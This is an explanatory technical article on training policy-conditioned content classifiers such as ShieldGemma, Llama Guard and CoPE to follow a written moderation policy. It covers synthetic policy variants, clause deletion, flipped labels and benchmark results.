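# Training content classifiers to follow any written policy: synthetic policies, edited clauses and flipped labels

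## How a classifier can be given a policy and still ignore it

A content classifier is a program that judges whether a text or an image breaks a set of rules. Social networks run classifiers on posts. Companies that offer chatbots run them on what users type and what the chatbot replies, and people usually call these classifiers guardrails or guard models. The rules come from a policy, a written text that sets out which content is prohibited and which is allowed. Each rule, definition or exception in a policy is a clause.

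A medical site allows nudity that a children's site prohibits, and a newspaper needs descriptions of violence that a general-purpose chatbot may have to block. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyShiftGuard*, therefore treat acceptability as depending on both the image and the policy in force, and the same holds for text.

The makers of most classifiers collect thousands of examples, label them under one policy and train a model on the labels. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) that such a classifier "never actually sees the safety policy" and has to infer it from what the prohibited examples have in common. The classifier therefore has a fixed taxonomy, a set list of harm categories whose meaning it learned in training. If the policy changes, someone has to retrain the classifier.

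A policy-conditioned classifier takes the policy as a second input. Write x for the content and P for the policy, a list of clauses. The task is then a function

f(x, P) = y

where y is either "violation" or "allowed". Some systems also return the number of the violated clause or a written explanation. A fixed-taxonomy classifier computes only f(x). Between the two sits the case that causes the trouble: a policy-blind classifier accepts both inputs, but its answer depends on x alone, so f(x, P) is the same for every P.

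For an example, take an invented policy for a video-game forum:

> Prohibited: posts that offer, sell or ask for software that gives a player an unfair advantage in online matches. Allowed: complaints about cheaters, and cheats for single-player games.

Someone posts: "Anyone got an aimbot that still works after Tuesday's patch? Only need it for ranked." (An aimbot aims a player's weapon automatically, and ranked matches are online.) The correct verdict is "violation", under the first clause. If the forum's owners delete that clause, the correct verdict for the same post becomes "allowed". A classifier that went by general harmfulness would probably allow the post under both versions of the policy, which is correct only after the deletion.

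In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that take a policy and a piece of content and return a conclusion with their reasoning. OpenAI advertises the models with the words "Bring your own policy".

### ShieldGemma and the slot for a guideline

Google's ShieldGemma, from July 2024, is old, but its design is simple enough to show the whole problem. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ShieldGemma*, trained Google's Gemma 2 language models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, to answer one question with Yes or No. According to Google's *Model Page*, the prompt opens with a sentence that casts the model as a policy expert. The user's message comes next, between markers for the start and end of a turn, followed by the chatbot's reply if that is what needs checking. Then comes the guideline, for instance a sentence headed "No Hate Speech" that bars content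 promoting hate on grounds such as race or religion. The prompt ends by asking whether the message violates that guideline.

An operator can type any text at all into the guideline's place. The answer comes out as a score, because the software reads off the probabilities p(Yes) and p(No) that the model assigns to the two possible first words and combines them:

score = (p(Yes)^(1/T) + α) / (p(Yes)^(1/T) + p(No)^(1/T) + 2α)

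Here the temperature, T, sharpens or flattens the contrast between Yes and No, and α pulls the score towards one half. Zeng and colleagues set T to 1 and α to 0 for their reported results, so the score is p(Yes) divided by p(Yes) + p(No). If the model gives Yes a probability of 0.6 and No 0.2, the score is 0.75. Setting α to 0.1 would lower it to 0.70. The operator then chooses a threshold and blocks content that scores above it.

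The training data was narrow. A language model wrote 100,000 raw examples, all in English, on four types of harm: hate speech, dangerous content, sexual content and harassment. The team added 20,000 more varied or more difficult examples and 14,000 from an existing Anthropic dataset, then used a selection algorithm to reduce the total to 15,000, of which 10,500 were used for training. Three human raters labelled each example, and the team used the majority label. The labels covered violence and obscenity as well as the original four harms, but these two were scarce (the 4,500 test examples included 70 violent and 40 obscene ones). The team then used supervised fine-tuning, which continues training an existing model on inputs paired with their correct answers.

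Zeng and colleagues describe distinct definitions for the different harm types, but they do not describe examples in which the definition of hate speech changes and the labels change with it. The model does have to identify which guideline it has received, because one message can violate the harassment guideline and comply with the sexual-content one, but it can do this from the heading alone. A model that recognised "No Hate Speech" and then applied a general idea of hate speech would have done almost as well in training. If the same heading then introduced a guideline that protects only two named groups, nothing in the model's training would push it towards a different answer.

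Some evidence suggests that classifiers do follow the policy they are given. The ShieldGemma models did well on a public OpenAI test set, with an F1 of 0.81 to 0.82, using that set's own definitions of eight categories, including self-harm, which was not one of the six labels. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged items that are violations, and recall, the share of violations that are flagged.) Zeng and colleagues see this as some generalisation to new harm types and ask for more experiments. But it is weak evidence of policy-following, because almost any policy covers self-harm and a model with only a general notion of harm would do nearly as well.

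Google warns that ShieldGemma is "highly sensitive" to how the user describes the safety principles and may perform unpredictably. A classifier with this sensitivity can still ignore what the policy says, because its score can change with the wording without moving in the direction the wording requires.

ShieldGemma 2, the 2025 image version, is a clearer example. Google's *ShieldGemma model card* gives a prompt with a slot for the policy and an instruction to "very clearly follow the specific language" of the policy. Song and colleagues tested the model on images paired with several policies, chosen so that the right answer often changed. It was right 50.8% of the time, which is about chance. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) notes a similar problem outside Google, where LlavaGuard's developers advertised their image classifier as configurable but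 trained and tested it within a single policy.

### What happens when the policy changes

Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*. They had 13 language models, released between 2024 and early 2026, judge whether prompts were safe. Three were specialised safety models, including gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. Human annotators had already recorded each prompt's category and severity, so the team could work out the correct answer under any definition of "unsafe" they chose.

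The team first found that including the definition hardly mattered, changing average accuracy by no more than about 0.02. That alone proves little, since the definition resembled the ones that AI companies already train on, so the team changed it. In one variant, every mention of self-harm was safe and every mention of sexual content was unsafe. In another, any mention of a sensitive category was unsafe, however neutral. On a set of 779 prompts in four languages, the judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts but changed about 5%.

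To test whether the new definitions were just hard to apply, Alloula and colleagues kept the same definitions but removed the safety vocabulary, so that the judges sorted prompts into class 1 and class 2. The verdicts then changed more than twice as often. They also tried a policy under which only ball sports were unsafe, and most judges applied it without error. But the Claude models in the test and Cohere's small Tiny Aya got between 15% and 45% of cases wrong when the content was harmful in the ordinary sense and the sports policy allowed it. So most of these models could apply an unfamiliar rule, and the failures occurred where the rule conflicted with a view of harm that the models had already learned. Two variants of one definition are limited evidence for a general claim, but the comparison with classes 1 and 2 is hard to explain any other way.

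Training a model on policies does not automatically make it follow them. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) took content that violated a policy and deleted only the violated clause from the policy, so that the correct answer became "allowed". Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, switched correctly in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it wrote out its reasoning first. DynaGuard-8B, a guard model built to take policies from its users, switched in only 36%. Qwen may have done better partly because it tends to answer "allowed" in general, as its F1 under the full policy was poor. Still, DynaGuard's figure is low for a model built for this purpose. When the entire policy was deleted, however, all three models answered "allowed" for nearly everything. Their answers evidently depended more on whether a policy was present than on which clauses it contained.

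*SingGuard* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) attributes this failure to a learned shortcut from surface patterns in the content to fixed labels. Its test of 2,000 examples can separate this shortcut from a general bias towards one answer. When the supplied policy made "allowed" correct, Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model for text and images, scored 94% on content that is harmless by default and 74% on content that is harmful by default. When the policy made "violation" correct, it scored 52% on normally harmful content and 38% on normally harmless content. The model was heavily biased towards "allowed" throughout, but a conflict between the policy and the default label also lowered its score by 20 points when "allowed" was correct and by 14 when "violation" was correct.

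Ordinary scores can hide the fact that a classifier ignores its policy. GuardReasoner-VL-3B, an image guard model, had an F1 of 59.2 in the test by Song and colleagues. It scored only 3.2 out of 100 when they paired examples that had the same image but different correct answers, and gave credit only if the model got both right. The F1 is also unimpressive, because a program that flags everything would get 67 on a test where half the correct answers are "violation" (50% precision and 100% recall).

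Larger models are better at following a written policy, but they are still not dependable. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark that supplies policies in the prompt, found ten frontier language models and five configurable guard models "far from reliable", especially where clauses depend on one another or define new concepts.

### The arithmetic of the shortcut

Training can produce a classifier that ignores its policy even when every training example includes one. As a hypothetical example, suppose 1,000 texts are each paired with the same 5 policies, which makes 5,000 examples. Policies written for real platforms overlap a lot, so suppose all five agree on 900 of the texts and split 3 to 2 on the other 100.

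A policy-blind classifier gives a text the same verdict under every policy. It can be right on all 900 agreed texts under all 5 policies, which makes 4,500 correct answers. On each of the 100 disputed texts, its best choice is the majority verdict, which is right under 3 policies and wrong under 2. That adds 300 correct answers, for a total of 4,800 out of 5,000, or 96%.

A classifier that ignores the policy scores 96%, while one that uses the policy but gets one answer in twenty wrong scores 95%. Ignoring the policy is also easier to learn, because the underlying language model already has a notion of harm, while matching content to clauses has to be learned. Only 200 of the 5,000 examples, those where the policy and that notion disagree, train the classifier to use the policy. F1 would not reveal the problem either. If half the correct answers are violations and the 200 disputed texts are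 split evenly between violations and non-violations, the F1 of the classifier that ignores the policy is also 96%.

If the policies split 3 to 2 on every text, the best blind classifier gets 3,000 out of 5,000 right, or 60%. In general, its maximum accuracy is 1 − s(1 − m), where s is the share of texts in dispute and m is the share of policies on the majority side for those texts.

| Texts in dispute | Split among policies | Best policy-blind accuracy | Errors that only reading the policy can remove |
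| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 3 to 2 | 96% | 200 of 5,000 |
| 100% | 3 to 2 | 60% | 2,000 of 5,000 |
| 100% | 1 to 1 | 50% | 1,000 of 2,000 |

### What the arithmetic recommends

The remedy is to fill the training data with content that gets different labels under different policies, and to split those labels as evenly as possible. Most of the field's terms refer to parts of this approach.

A label flip occurs when a policy change alters the correct label for the same content, as when the forum deleted its clause on cheating software. A matched pair is two examples with the same content, where one policy prohibits it and the other allows it. A policy-blind classifier gives both examples the same label, so it gets exactly one right. This is why Song and colleagues' paired score drops so low when their F1 does not.

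The policies that platforms publish do not disagree with each other enough, so more disagreement has to come from two other sources. The first is policy perturbation, which means changing an existing policy by deleting, adding, narrowing, widening or rewording clauses. Rewording alone should not change the label, so reworded policies teach a model not to change its verdict just because the phrasing is new. The second is the synthetic policy, a policy or rule written wholly or partly by a language model for training or testing. The two overlap, because a language model can make the changes to an existing policy.

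Even splits alone are not enough. With five policies in the training set, a model could learn to recognise each by its title or opening words and store a separate habit for each one. It would score up to 100% on the training examples, including the label flips, but be unable to apply a sixth policy. ShieldGemma's handful of guidelines encouraged the same kind of learning. Researchers are therefore interested in using many policies, and in testing on held-out policies, which they keep out of training. A good score on held-out policies proves more when they differ more from the training ones, because a lightly edited copy of a familiar policy is a much easier test than a policy on a new subject.

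*CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) builds its training set on this reasoning. Each example contains a policy, a text and a label that follows from the policy. The labels contradict one another across policies, so no single set of values could account for all of them. Researchers test which parts of such a training method matter by running an ablation, an experiment that removes one part and measures how much worse the model performs.

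The plan works only if each policy determines the label in every case, an assumption built into the invented numbers. Chakrabarti and colleagues give the example of a policy that prohibits "offensive content about protected groups". A labeller applying it has to rely on a general sense of what is offensive, and a model trained on those labels can do well by relying on the same sense. A vague policy therefore brings the shortcut back, even if the training set also contains many contradictory policies.

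## Writing clear policies in stricter and looser versions

CoPE, short for Content Policy Evaluator, is a small model that takes an English text and a written policy and answers yes or no. Zentropi, a start-up that makes content-labelling tools, released the first version, CoPE-A, in December 2024, and described the method a year later in a paper with researchers at Stanford. Much of the paper is about how to write policies that give a definite answer.

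Chakrabarti and colleagues call a policy deterministic if readers who apply it independently to the same texts reach the same verdicts. They ask for an F1 of at least 0.9 between readers. In place of the vague rule on offensive content, they suggest a rule against calls for violence that defines "violence" and lists the protected groups. An odd definition or an unusual list helps in training because a model cannot predict it without the policy. The verdicts need not be wise, so a policy that prohibited only insults to dentists would work if everyone could tell which posts it covered.

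Some standards will never meet this requirement. Willner (2026), in *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale*, gives the example of "this feels creepy", which a machine may be unable to interpret. Willner, who co-founded Zentropi and wrote the CoPE paper with Chakrabarti, limits the method to categories where people can reasonably agree on what a policy means.

### The format of a policy

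Every CoPE policy defines its subject, lists what violates the policy (the inclusions) and the exceptions (the exclusions), and gives examples of borderline cases. The template in Zentropi's *CoPE-A* (2024), the first model's documentation, also has a place for recurring terms and for instructions on reading ambiguous language. Here is an invented policy, in roughly this format, on toxicity, which the CoPE team defines narrowly as incivility towards other people in the conversation.

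> Subject: incivility towards other participants.
>
> Terms: an insulting name is a noun that belittles a person. The mild names are "clown", "goof" and "muppet".
>
> Includes: threats against another participant; calling another participant an insulting name.
>
> Excludes: messages that contain only mild names and no threat; insults to people outside the conversation.
>
> Borderline example: "Your argument is idiotic" is allowed, because it describes the argument, not the person.

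The policies allow only two answers, so that labels can be compared directly across competing definitions of one harm and across different harms. Two-answer policies can still be used for rules with more than two outcomes. Karg's site *Would it stay up?* uses CoPE to apply social networks' written rules on hate speech, some of which provide for reduced reach or a warning label as well as removal. The site runs CoPE on a separate yes-or-no question for each outcome and shows the most severe one that applies.

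The team also left out any criterion that depends on whether a claim is true or what its author intended, because readers would have to guess at both from the text alone. Many real rules depend on truth or intent, however, and the CoPE-A model did not learn to apply them. *CoPE-A* warns that the model cannot make judgements that need outside verification, such as identifying misinformation, unless the policy supplies the facts.

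Because of these constraints, the team chose seven subjects: hate speech, sexual content, violent threats, harassment, self-harm, drug sales and toxicity. In each, they could find texts ranging from mild to extreme.

### Binocular Labeling

The team's procedure for finding unclear passages, Binocular Labeling, compares the labels that the same texts receive under two wordings of one policy.

1. A person drafts the policy. Call this version Main.
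2. Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic language model, rewrites Main, changing as much of the language as it can while keeping the style, format, length and meaning. A person then fixes the formatting and any strange word choices. Call the result Alt.
3. SafetyKit, a moderation tool that runs GPT-4 in several reasoning passes, labels a collection of texts under Alt and then labels the same texts under Main.
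4. Reviewers set aside every text that received the same label twice. For each of the others, they keep whichever label is more faithful to Main.
5. The team revises Main, using what the reviewers noticed and the explanations that SafetyKit gives for its labels.
6. The team repeats steps 2 to 5 until the F1 between the two sets of labels is above 0.9. A final round of manual corrections follows.

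Suppose the toxicity policy above began as a single line, "Prohibited: insults to another participant", and the rewording was "Users may not demean one another". SafetyKit labels 200 texts under both (the numbers are invented):

| | Main: violation | Main: allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alt: violation | 60 | 15 |
| Alt: allowed | 9 | 116 |

If a is the number of texts that both wordings prohibit, and b and c are the two kinds of disagreement, then

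F1 = 2a / (2a + b + c) = 120 / 144 = 0.83

The score is the same whichever wording counts as correct. It leaves out the 116 texts that both wordings allow, so adding obviously harmless posts cannot raise it. Plain agreement, which includes those texts, is 88%.

The reviewers now read 24 texts instead of 200. They find that 14 attack an argument rather than the person who made it, and 10 insult someone outside the conversation. The draft covers neither case clearly. The writer adds an exclusion for outsiders and a borderline example about arguments, and SafetyKit labels everything again. This time both wordings prohibit 70 texts and allow 121. One wording alone prohibits 4 of the remaining texts, and the other alone prohibits 5. F1 is 140 / 149, or 0.94, and the policy passes.

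This method spares reviewers a lot of work and exposure to unpleasant material, but the F1 score only measures consistency. Suppose 10 of the 70 agreed violations are complaints such as "He called me a moron, can a moderator step in?" The policy allows these because the writer is only quoting an insult. If SafetyKit flags them under both wordings, no reviewer sees them in step 4, and the F1 score stays at 0.94 even though 5% of the labels are wrong. The final manual corrections would probably miss them too, because the team again inspected texts on which SafetyKit's labels had differed.

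A labeller that ignored the policy would give identical labels under Main and Alt and score a perfect 1.0 in the first round, so the score cannot distinguish a clear policy from an ignored one. The team would presumably have noticed a labeller that ignored policies completely, because its labels would also have stayed the same under stricter and looser policies. A partial failure is harder to notice. If GPT-4 always labelled some kind of content the same way, whatever the policy said, the matching labels would be counted as clarity under Binocular Labeling.

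Chakrabarti and colleagues define determinism by agreement among human readers, but their stopping rule measures agreement between two runs of the same software, and they report no figures for people. A text that GPT-4 reads the same way in two wordings is plausibly also clear to people, but this would have been easy to check on a few hundred texts.

### The strictness ladder

Once a policy passes, Contradictory Example Training turns it into many conflicting policies. It starts with a moderately strict seed policy because such policies tend to have many inclusions and exceptions, which can be cut or extended to make the policy stricter or looser.

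The team wrote four variants of each seed. For a looser variant they removed or narrowed inclusions and added or widened exceptions, and for a stricter one they did the reverse. The result is a ladder of five policies. Take the message "Did you even read the article, you clown? It's on page two." With the invented policy above as the seed, its label changes as follows:

| Policy | What it prohibits | Label |
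| --- | --- | --- |
| Loosest | Threats against participants | Allowed |
| Looser | Threats, and insulting names that contain profanity | Allowed |
| Seed | Threats and insulting names, except mild names | Allowed |
| Stricter | Threats and all insulting names | Violation |
| Strictest | Threats, all insulting names, and condescending questions | Violation |

Labels change between policies only for texts that fall between extremes such as a death threat, which violates all five policies, and a thank-you note, which violates none. The team therefore needed subjects with a wide range of intensity. A dataset of mostly blatant abuse would have produced few label flips, however many policies they wrote.

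Each variant goes through its own rounds of Binocular Labeling. The model then trains on the reworded Alt as its policy text instead of Main, with labels that come from Main and that reviewers correct manually. The five policies on a ladder therefore differ in phrasing as well as strictness, even where they cover the same content. The drawback is that the training text differs slightly from the one that produced the labels, so the reviewers have to catch any change of meaning that the rewording introduced.

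In some of the seven areas, the team then made three to five small definitional edits to each of the five policies, which gave about 15 to 25 policies per seed. One such edit removed a group from the list that a hate speech policy protects. No model reworded the policies at this step. SafetyKit relabelled the same texts under each edited policy, and people reviewed the differences. In the toxicity example, an edit might delete the word "clown" from the seed policy's list of mild names. The message about page two then becomes a violation, although the rest of the policy is unchanged.

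These small edits matter more than their modest place in the paper suggests, because a ladder alone leaves a shortcut open. A model could estimate how severe a text is, s(x), and how much the policy tolerates, t(P), and report a violation whenever

s(x) > t(P)

It would need to judge how strict a policy is, but it would not have to match text to clauses. It could be right every time on the five policies in the table. It would also do well on policies of intermediate strictness, and Chakrabarti and colleagues name generalisation to intermediate positions as the goal of the training. Deleting "clown" from the list defeats this shortcut, because a message with "clown" in it becomes a violation while the same message with "muppet" is still allowed, and no single threshold separates two words of equal severity. But Chakrabarti and colleagues do not name the areas that received such edits or give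 separate scores for them.

The training set was small for the field. *CoPE-A* reports about 60,000 labels, each for a unique pair of policy and text. It does not give the number of policies, but if between one and six areas received the definitional edits, there were between 45 and 155 policies, with an average of roughly 400 to 1,300 labels each.

This procedure doesn't guarantee that a given text appears with both labels. Zentropi later added that guarantee for a smaller tool, described in *CoPE Streaming Probe* (2026). The tool is a linear classifier that uses CoPE-A's internal activations to score a text word by word while a chatbot is still writing it. In its training data of 9,845 examples, every text appears as a violation under one policy and as allowed under another, and every policy appears with texts of both kinds. The first condition stops the probe from flagging every mention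 of self-harm, and the second stops it from flagging everything when the policy looks strict. On an internal test, the probe reached an F1 of 0.859 at the position where CoPE-A gives its answer, about the same as CoPE-A itself.

### Training and scores

The team trained an adapter on Gemma 2 9B, from the same family of Google models that ShieldGemma uses. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged. For a weight matrix W, LoRA learns two narrow matrices, B and A, and the adapted model computes with W + BA. Since B and A contain far fewer numbers than W, training takes few resources and the adapter is a small file.

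The prompt contains an instruction, the policy and the text. CoPE-A returns one token, 1 if the text meets the criteria for any label in the policy and 0 if it does not. A verdict takes less than 200 milliseconds on a single Nvidia A100 data-centre chip. The tradeoff for this speed is that CoPE-A gives no reasons, so nobody can tell from its answer which clause it applied, or whether it applied any.

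For testing, the team set aside some of the texts and some of the policy variants at random. They also used Ethos, a public hate speech dataset whose labelling guidelines are available. The baselines were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's general-purpose Llama 3.1 8B and two classifiers with fixed taxonomies, ShieldGemma and Meta's Llama Guard 3. Each figure is an F1 in per cent:

| Test | CoPE-A | GPT-4o | ShieldGemma 9B | Llama Guard 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
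| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hate speech | 91 | 87 | 80 | 74 | 73 |
| Toxicity | 90 | 75 | – | – | 49 |
| Sexual content | 89 | 82 | 85 | 60 | 64 |
| Self-harm | 88 | 88 | 78 | 73 | 70 |
| Harassment | 73 | 30 | 52 | – | 50 |
| Ethos (hate speech) | 84 | 84 | 82 | 83 | 74 |

Matching or beating GPT-4o everywhere is a good result for a model of this size. The two models fail differently. On harassment, GPT-4o flagged nothing wrongly but missed five out of six violations. On toxicity, it found 89% of the violations, but more than a third of the texts it flagged were allowed. CoPE-A's precision and recall are usually closer together. Harassment was CoPE-A's weakest area, and Chakrabarti and colleagues do not know whether the data was inconsistent or the subject is difficult. They say they evaluated all seven areas but publish no scores for violent threats or drug sales.

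### Whether this proves policy interpretation

Chakrabarti and colleagues conclude that their method can produce "true policy interpretation rather than policy memorization". The scores are compatible with that but do not establish it, mainly because the paper reports no ablation that isolates the effect of the contradictory labels. Such an ablation would train the same base model on the same number of examples without contradictions, for instance by pairing each text with only one policy, and compare it with the original fine-tuned model on the strictness variants. The paper also does not include the untuned Gemma 2 9B, and Llama 3.1 8B is a poor substitute because it is a different model. The gains could come from contradictory labels, from fine-tuning on any labels by this team, or from a good choice of base model.

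The test policies are also similar to the training policies. They are variants drawn at random from the same seven families, so a test policy may differ from a training policy by one deleted category. Success on them shows that CoPE-A can follow new stricter or looser versions of the policies it was trained on, which is useful to a platform that adjusts its hate speech rules every few months. How the model would handle a policy on a subject outside the seven remains untested.

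CoPE-A has another advantage over GPT-4o on the internal tests, because its training labels and the test answers both came from SafetyKit's verdicts, partly corrected by people. If SafetyKit tends to apply some kind of clause broadly, CoPE-A will have learned to do the same and will score higher for it, while GPT-4o, which was not trained on those labels, will lose points.

Ethos avoids this problem because outsiders labelled it under their own guidelines. Chakrabarti and colleagues cite CoPE-A's score of 84 on Ethos as a sign of strong generalisation to unseen policies. But Llama Guard 3 scored 83 and ShieldGemma 82, and both have fixed taxonomies. If classifiers that rely on a learned idea of hate speech can come this close, a score of 84 does not require reading the policy.

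The toxicity result is better evidence. The team's definition is much narrower than the ordinary meaning of the word, so a model that applied the ordinary meaning would flag too much. GPT-4o seems to have made that mistake, with a precision of 64%, while CoPE-A reached 93%. But the training policies on toxicity presumably used the same narrow definition, so CoPE-A may have learned it during training rather than taken it from the test policy. Testing with a policy that uses a third definition would separate the two explanations.

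Some people have used CoPE with policies less like those it was trained on. In January 2026 Willner described spending about an hour building a policy to catch requests for an image generator to undress real people. The resulting labeller performed well on real requests from the social network X, but those examples had also helped to shape the policy. Willner had not tried a second dataset and expected somewhat lower accuracy on one. Karg's site has CoPE judge the same statements under 29 versions of nine platforms' hate speech rules, which were not written for Zentropi's template. Hate speech is one of the seven familiar subjects, though, and the site has no independent labels to compare the verdicts with. Karg warns that the model can misread a rule and links each verdict to the text so that visitors can check.

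### CoPE-B

In May 2026 Zentropi released a second generation, CoPE-B-A4B. It uses Google's Gemma 4 26B, a mixture-of-experts model that activates 3.8 billion of its 25.2 billion parameters for each token. The policy and text together can be up to 256,000 tokens long, up from 8,000 in CoPE-A. The model's documentation, *CoPE-B-A4B*, describes the same training on contradictory labels across permissive, moderate and stringent policies. The labels come from a pipeline that makes four passes over the data with the help of a language model.

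The documentation fills two gaps in the paper. It gives scores for all seven areas, and it includes the base model without any CoPE training:

| Area | CoPE-A | CoPE-B | Gemma 4 26B, untuned | GPT-5.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drugs | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Harassment | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Hate speech | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Self-harm | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
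| Sexual content | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Toxicity | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Violence | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Average | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

The training raised Gemma 4's average F1 by 0.05, mostly through gains on toxicity and violence. Over the other five areas, CoPE-B averages 0.82, the untuned model 0.81 and GPT-5.4 0.84. The untuned model scores higher than CoPE-B on drugs and sexual content. On toxicity, GPT-5.4 caught every violation, but 59% of what it flagged was allowed.

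So the training helps most where the test policy differs from general models' default definitions (Zentropi calls the toxicity policy unique). This result fits two explanations equally well: CoPE-B applies the written policy while the other models apply their default definition of toxicity, or CoPE-B learned this team's definitions. The comparison with untuned Gemma can't distinguish between them, because ordinary fine-tuning on labels without contradictions might have taught the same definitions. The documentation refers readers to the paper for ablation studies, but the December 2025 version has none.

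The small differences in the table deserve little weight. Zentropi's recall figures are all multiples of 1/30 for drugs, 1/33 for toxicity and 1/39 for violence. The test set therefore probably contains only 30 to 40 violations in each of these areas, so a single text can change a model's recall by about three percentage points. Sampling variation alone could easily produce CoPE-B's lead of 0.03 over GPT-5.4.

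CoPE-A's scores changed considerably between the two tests. Its F1 for hate speech is 0.91 in the paper and 0.81 here, and for toxicity it fell from 0.90 to 0.77, while sexual content rose from 0.89 to 0.95. Zentropi relabelled the test data in the meantime and may have changed the texts and policies too, so we can't tell how much of the change comes from the labels. CoPE-A's original four-point lead over GPT-4o on hate speech is smaller than the later ten-point drop in its own score. Its lowest score is 0.68 for drugs, which the paper doesn't report.

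Zentropi states that no test policy or test text occurs in the training data. It calls the test policies novel but does not say how much they differ from the training policies. A training policy with one line deleted would count as a different text. ROOST, an organisation that promotes open safety tools, praised the documentation's rigour when it welcomed CoPE-B to its model community. ROOST also reported that safety teams lack reliable benchmarks for such models, and that the problem is harder when users supply their own policies.

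### From accuracy to steerability

Zentropi says that CoPE-B's main improvement over CoPE-A is in steerability, by which it means following different policies on the same content. Average F1 is a poor measure of that. In November 2026 Zentropi's *Our Birthday Present to the Trust & Safety Community* (2026) gave results from the company's own steerability benchmark:

| Model | Steerability | Average F1 in the CoPE-B tests |
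| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.777 | 0.78 |
| CoPE-B-S1 | 0.766 | – |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.724 | 0.75 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.516 | 0.75 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.045 | 0.52 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b have the same average F1 but differ by 0.2 on steerability. Llama Guard 4, which has a fixed taxonomy, scores more than half of the maximum F1 but almost zero on steerability. One would expect this pattern if F1 mostly rewards a sound general idea of harm and the newer benchmark does not.

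CoPE-B-S1, from October 2026, is the latest member of the family. Zentropi's *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026) explains that the model can answer many policy questions about a text in one pass, at roughly constant cost, where the earlier models answered one. On the benchmark it comes just behind GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model. Zentropi can therefore offer similar steerability for much less money. It lists CoPE-B-S1 at 1 cent per million tokens, after a free allowance, and GPT-5.4 at $2.50. There is also a version of CoPE-B for images. Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B-MM* reports an average F1 of 0.82 for it on text, but no image scores, because Zentropi knows of no standard benchmark for steerable image classification.

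Zentropi's *Optimizing our Policy Optimizers* (2026) describes a tool that reverses Binocular Labeling by starting from a customer's labelled examples and looking for a policy that fits them. The tool writes many revisions of a policy, with new phrasings, extra clauses or narrower exceptions. It runs CoPE on the examples under each revision, without retraining the model, and keeps the revisions whose results agree best with the labels.

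The same tool raises doubt about how literally CoPE follows a policy. Zentropi advises customers moving from CoPE-A to CoPE-B to optimise their policies again, because the newer model detects finer distinctions and the best phrasing may change. It also says a better-matched policy can fix CoPE-B's lower score on sexual content. If a policy determined one answer and both models followed it faithfully, the same wording would work for both. In practice, the verdict still depends partly on the model, and a policy tuned until CoPE gives the desired answers may be less clear to a human moderator or another classifier than the original draft.

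## Deleting, editing and adding clauses, then recomputing the label

The CoPE team relabelled its texts every time it edited a policy. Most datasets of harmful content allow a method that takes less work, because they already record the kind of harm in each text. If a text violates clause 3 of a policy and nothing else, a program can delete clause 3 and change the label to "allowed" without anyone reading the text again.

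Let V(x, P) be the set of prohibitions in policy P that content x violates. The correct label is "violation" if this set has at least one member. Deleting a group of prohibitions, D, changes the label to "allowed" only if D includes every member of V(x, P). A shorter list of prohibitions normally prohibits less, so turning acceptable content into a violation requires widening a clause or adding a new one.

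### Llama Guard's deleted categories

Meta's first Llama Guard, from December 2023, is an early example of deletion. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on three quarters of a set of 13,997 user prompts and chatbot replies, which Meta's in-house experts had labelled under six categories of harm. The model's input includes a numbered list of the categories with a description of each. The model answers "safe" or "unsafe" and gives the numbers of any violated categories.

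An operator may want only some of the six categories, so the team altered the training examples in three ways:

1. They removed a random number of categories that the content did not violate, and kept the label.
2. They removed all the violated categories and changed the label to "safe".
3. They shuffled the category numbers and changed the answers to match.

Only the second change flips labels. The first is still useful because without it the model could learn that a short list means "safe". The third stops the model from memorising, say, that number 3 always means criminal planning.

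Inan and colleagues ran no ablation of these changes, but one of their tests shows that Llama Guard's output depends on which category is in its prompt. They put a single category in the prompt and counted content that violated only the other five as safe. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision across all thresholds (1 is perfect). On user prompts, Llama Guard scored 0.69 for sexual content. A classifier that ignored the policy would score about 0.04, even if it separated harmful from harmless prompts perfectly, because only 283 of the 6,769 harmful prompts in the dataset were sexual. For criminal planning, the most common category, Llama Guard scored 0.93 and the classifier that ignored the policy would score about 0.58.

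Like ShieldGemma, Llama Guard could have achieved this by recognising category names, since Inan and colleagues don't mention editing the descriptions. When they put OpenAI's categories in the prompt, the score on OpenAI's public test set rose from 0.837 to 0.847, but that doesn't rule this out because Meta and OpenAI prohibit much the same things.

### LPG's sampled lists

Li and colleagues, whose deletion test found a weakness in DynaGuard-8B, also built their own guard model, LPG (Latent Policy Guardrail), by fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on 40,041 examples from seven datasets. Two of these, DynaBench and GuardSet-X, already contain written rules. The other five have only harm categories, so the team rewrote each category as a one-sentence rule, such as a ban on instructions for making illegal drugs.

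Each example then gets its own policy. A program draws 4 to 10 rules from the dataset's collection, always including the ones the text violates, and puts them in random order, so the same list almost never appears twice in training. In 30% of cases, it also adds one or two rules from another dataset.

The random order addresses a weakness the team had found in other guard models. Reordering the rules in GuardSet-X should not change any verdict, but it lowered DynaGuard-8B's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%.

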